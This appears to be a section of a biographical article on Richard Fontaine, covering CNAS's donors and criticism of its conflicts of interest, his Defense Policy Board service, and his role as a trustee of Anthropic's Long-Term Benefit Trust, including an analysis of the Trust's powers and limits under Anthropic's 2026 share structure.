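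CNAS also works on domestic AI policy. In 2025 it published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, on the Trump administration's plan for AI. That December, Fontaine and Flournoy (2025) told supporters in *Investing in National Security* that CNAS had "deepened" its work on AI, drone warfare and technological competition with China. Fontaine oversees this research as chief executive and is not an AI researcher himself.

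### Donors and conflicts of interest

CNAS had revenue of $14.4 million in the year to September 2023, according to Cause IQ, which compiles charities' tax filings. About $13.3 million of it came from grants and contributions. CNAS publishes its donors' names every year, and they have included:

- defence companies such as Northrop Grumman, Boeing and Lockheed Martin
- technology companies that develop AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft
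- oil companies and banks, including Chevron, BP and JP Morgan
- foundations, of which Good Ventures has given the most, at $3.5 million, in the records collected by Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*
- governments, including the American one.

The defence money has drawn the most criticism. In a review cited by Responsible Statecraft, the Center for International Policy found that, of 50 large think tanks, CNAS received the most money from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. Fontaine was president for most of that time. In 2026 CNAS was still among the top three recipients, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*.

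The Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021) accused CNAS of making recommendations that would benefit its donors. A Revolving Door Project researcher described several cases in Responsible Statecraft. CNAS had proposed spending tens of billions of dollars on extra B-21 bombers without mentioning in the report that their manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, was its largest defence donor. It had also supported lifting a ban on American crude oil exports while taking money from four oil companies that lobbied on the ban. Common Dreams (2021) also cited a CNAS study that favoured selling drones to close partners but did not disclose CNAS's financial arrangement with the United Arab Emirates.

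A CNAS spokesman, Cole Stevens, replied that the centre takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres" to its policy on intellectual independence. He also pointed to the list of donors on its website. Under its published rules, CNAS accepts money only if it keeps full control over the work, and it puts this condition in writing to each donor.

This does not really answer the complaint about disclosure. Someone reading about the B-21 should not have to search a separate list to learn who paid the institution that published the report. CNAS has sometimes done a little better. In *Internet Freedom*, Fontaine and Rogers named the two foundations that paid for the study and warned that some organisations with an interest in the subject also funded CNAS, though they did not say which. *Natural Allies* listed a Lockheed Martin executive among the people who endorsed its recommendations.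 The report called for more arms sales to India and stressed the importance of a fighter contract Lockheed was competing for.

It is harder to show that donors changed anyone's conclusions. The critics chose the examples and have their own views about foreign policy. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, wants the United States to use military force much less. Companies also give money to people who already agree with them, as Responsible Statecraft acknowledged. Fontaine's support for a strong military, for instance, is about what one would expect from someone who worked for McCain. But donors can influence a think tank without changing anyone's mind, because they affect which subjects it can afford to study. Flournoy said in 2014 that "every funder has intent", and CNAS tells companies that its corporate partners "shape strategic policy conversations".

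### The Trilateral Commission and the Defense Policy Board

Fontaine, who has spent much of his career arguing for stronger alliances, is also executive director of the Trilateral Commission's North America group. David Rockefeller, the American banker, founded the commission in 1973 to bring together politicians, executives and academics from North America, Europe and Japan. It later added other Asian countries. The commission has no official powers, but its members meet to discuss shared problems.

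His position on the Defense Policy Board was closer to government. The board advises on strategy, the size and shape of the armed forces, and regional policy. Fontaine joined in 2021, the year Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cleared out the Pentagon's advisory boards. The board does most of its work in private, so outsiders cannot tell what he advised or whether anyone acted on it.

He almost certainly lost the post in a second clear-out. The Intercept's *Hegseth Purges Defense Advisory Board After MAGA Came For It* (2025) reports that Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, removed the board's members on 23 April 2025 after a 45-day review of the Pentagon's advisory panels. The Pentagon said it needed changes to support its "new strategic direction". Days earlier, Dan Caldwell, an aide Hegseth had fired, had complained on Tucker Carlson's show that the board was full of people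 "incredibly hostile" to Trump. The Intercept did not mention Fontaine, but CNAS says his service ended that year, and his signatures from 2016 would have put him among the people Caldwell meant.

Hegseth appointed 15 new board members in 2026, including the technology investor Marc Andreessen. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026) described them as allies of the president. That year the Pentagon also said it would bar service members from certain programmes and fellowships at several institutions, including CNAS, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Anthropic had already announced Fontaine's appointment to its trust in June 2025, about six weeks after Hegseth dismissed the board.

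## Trustee at Anthropic since 2025

Fontaine joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust on 6 or 7 June 2025, depending on the source. As a trustee he votes on who sits on Anthropic's board, whereas in government he had prepared decisions for other people to make.

### The appointment

Anthropic attributed his appointment to his experience in government, including four years on the Defense Policy Board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, said Fontaine would bring a "critical perspective" on what increasingly powerful AI means for global security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had long believed that democracies needed to keep their lead in responsible AI development, and that Fontaine would help the Trust with decisions that would shape "the global balance of power".

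Fontaine needed little persuading of this, given his work on internet freedom and CNAS's research on competition with China. This shared outlook made him an obvious candidate, but it probably also makes him less likely to challenge Anthropic on the subject than a trustee who saw the competition itself as the main danger.

Fontaine began his statement by saying that, with "transformative AI on the near-term horizon", companies had to consider its effects on security, jobs and human relationships. People in the field use "transformative AI" for systems that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so this was a strong claim from someone whose think tank has mostly treated AI as a military technology. He did not give a date or say what companies should do differently.

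He added that his conversations with Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (Anthropic's president and Dario's sister) and the Trust had shown him that the company took these challenges seriously. He called the Trust "a valuable mechanism to help Anthropic's leadership navigate critical decisions", which makes it sound like a group of advisers. A year later, when announcing another trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check" on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees do advise the company's leaders, but any power they have to check those leaders comes from the Trust's right to choose directors.

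### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may put the public ahead of profit in some decisions. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter as an example (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell, because he had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more room to refuse.

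According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors largely decide how much weight to give each. Experts told Ortutay that the company also has wide leeway in how it measures whether it is benefiting society.

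Anthropic did not think this legal status was enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law permits directors to consider the public interest but makes them accountable only to stockholders. The company set up the Trust so that people with no shares in it would choose most of the directors.

The Trust does this with a single share of Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, currently four of the seven directors. The board oversees the executives, who run the company. Popular AI (2026), citing the filing, notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. For instance, they cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, but they can replace directors who refuse to delay it.

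The Trust has five seats. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some say in who oversees it. Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, which rules out shares but would not rule out a fee. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reassess them, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Fontaine was still a trustee in October 2026, so the others have presumably renewed his term at least once.

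Anthropic must also warn the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong based on the company's certificate of incorporation, loops (2026) assumes the warning is meant to give the Trust time to act through its directors.

### The founders' share and the employees' vote

Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Its 26 October filing set out five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

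| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
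| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. The founders therefore control those three seats and the Trust controls the other four, so public investors cannot elect any directors if the founders agree among themselves. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote.

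The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch, explains that the Trust's power over one of its four directors, the "designated" director, is also limited. If the Trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the matter to an employee vote.

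In a serious dispute, the employees could end up deciding whether the Trust gets its majority, because the Trust can fill three seats without anyone's approval and the founders can fill three. Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors there, but they exempt "controlled companies", and Anthropic counts as one because of the Trust's power over its board.

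### Trustees and directors since June 2025

When Fontaine joined, the other trustees came mostly from charities. Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which works on global health, and Zach Robinson headed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The effective altruism movement uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, and it took an early interest in the dangers of AI.

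Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, joined that month. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Daniela Amodei said Bernanke's judgement would help Anthropic anticipate how AI would affect workforces and economies.

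Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Stubbs, who joined in October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. One seat was still empty when he joined.

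Fontaine is now the second-longest-serving trustee, after Shah. He was also the first in a series of trustees from government and elite institutions, who have largely replaced those from charities. As a trustee he could take part in choosing Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs, but the Trust does not publish how individual trustees vote, so outsiders cannot know what part he played in those choices.

The same is true of the directors. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic praised for overseeing more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. It almost certainly also chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who worked in Trump's White House. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed him, but loops inferred that the Trust had, because stockholders had elected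 the directors in the other seats. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was already on the board when Fontaine joined.

When Anthropic filed to go public, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, the two directors the Trust added during Fontaine's time as a trustee. They therefore have the most direct responsibility for overseeing the company's safety work. Both have run or helped run very large companies, but neither made his career in AI safety.

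The Trust has been slower to fill its fourth seat. Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned from the board in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. The certificate in force in early October lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for at least five months he could have decided a vote that split along those lines. The trustees, including Fontaine, could have restored their majority by agreeing on a candidate. They may have had good reasons to take their time, such as wanting to find someone without conflicts of interest, but a body whose main power is appointing directors should not leave a seat empty for long.

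### Whether the Trust has real power

Critics have doubted the Trust's power since long before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that the Trust exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake. Such a trust is hard to set up even for people who sincerely want one, and a badly written agreement could unintentionally leave the trustees with little practical power.

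Outsiders could not check this, because Anthropic had not published the agreement. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. loops noted that the Trust also seemed to be a party to a separate unpublished voting agreement that could in principle require it to appoint particular directors.

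A more specific worry is that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, one of the three ways to amend it in 2023 needed only a supermajority of stockholders. Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard Law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but criticised it because a supermajority of investors could end it. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it defended the rules by saying that the arrangement was untried and might need correcting. It also said that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power.

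loops found no way for stockholders to override the Trust in the certificate that applied in early October 2026. Converting its special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. But he assumed that the trust agreement itself contained some way for a large majority to dissolve the Trust, which would fit the 2023 description.

It is also unclear who would defend the Trust's purpose in court. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, but this one serves a purpose, and its intended beneficiary is humanity in general. The agreement gives the right to enforce it to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The Trust is supposed to restrain these parties, so they would have little reason to sue trustees for being too timid.

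Still, "powerless" now looks too strong. Anthropic told investors in a filing with securities regulators that the Trust can generally elect and remove most of the board, and misleading investors there risks serious legal trouble. The Trust has also used this power. The founders' 50.1% should make it harder for outside investors to remove the Trust, since they could hardly reach a supermajority without the founders' support.

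The risk now comes more from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees can decide the outcome even without a formal vote. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and reinstated him four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then lost their seats, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressure if they tried to replace directors to stop a profitable product, and many employees would own shares that the decision might devalue.

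Appointing Narasimhan and Liddell did not test any of this, because Anthropic had little reason to object to either of them. Whether the trustees would recognise a safety problem early enough to act is a harder question. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and its membership supports his view. The filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but the four current trustees are a physicist, an economist, a foreign policy specialist and the head of a health charity. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024.

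Fontaine's background is useful for some of the decisions Anthropic faces, such as which governments should have access to its models. But he would have to rely on other people's advice about whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Leading a think tank while serving as a trustee

Fontaine helps choose the directors of an AI company while running an organisation that recommends AI policy to the government. A CNAS paper on chip exports, safety testing or military purchases could easily help Anthropic or one of its rivals. The overlap is growing as CNAS deepens its work on AI.

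The conflict could affect his work in either role. At CNAS, he might go easy on Anthropic or encourage research on problems that Anthropic wants the government to solve. As a trustee, he might hesitate to support a director who would bring Anthropic into conflict with officials or donors whom CNAS needs. Amazon and Google both give money to CNAS and own Anthropic stock, and Google also competes with Anthropic.

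There is a reasonable case for letting him do both jobs. He has no shares in Anthropic, so he does not profit if its business does well. CNAS's researchers sign their own reports. People with current knowledge of national security nearly always work for someone with an interest in it, and a Trust that excluded them would have to rely on retired people or do without that knowledge. Stubbs advises the government through JASON, and Cuéllar joined the Trust while leading a think tank that also publishes on AI policy.

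Fontaine's role gives him a non-financial interest in Anthropic. He now has some responsibility for the company's success in its mission, and would look bad if it did something reckless. Even without owning shares, he could prefer that CNAS's researchers reach conclusions that suit Anthropic, and they know about his role even if he never mentions it.

At least one trustee seems to have taken this kind of conflict seriously. Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees and the head of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, reportedly left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. His position was somewhat more delicate than Fontaine's, because RAND does far more research under government contract than CNAS does. A RAND study can be part of how the government makes a decision, whereas officials are freer to ignore a CNAS report. But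 this is a difference of degree, and the reason Matheny reportedly gave would also apply to Fontaine.

Cuéllar raised a related problem when he went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it about seven months after becoming a trustee. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason to avoid annoying its executives. A required gap between serving on the Trust and working at Anthropic would remove most of that incentive.

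CNAS requires donors to leave it in full control of its work, but this does not solve Fontaine's problem, because his link to Anthropic exists whether or not the company gives CNAS money. It would help more if CNAS disclosed his role in every paper that affects AI companies and had someone else approve those papers. His 2011 report on internet freedom went some way towards such disclosure.
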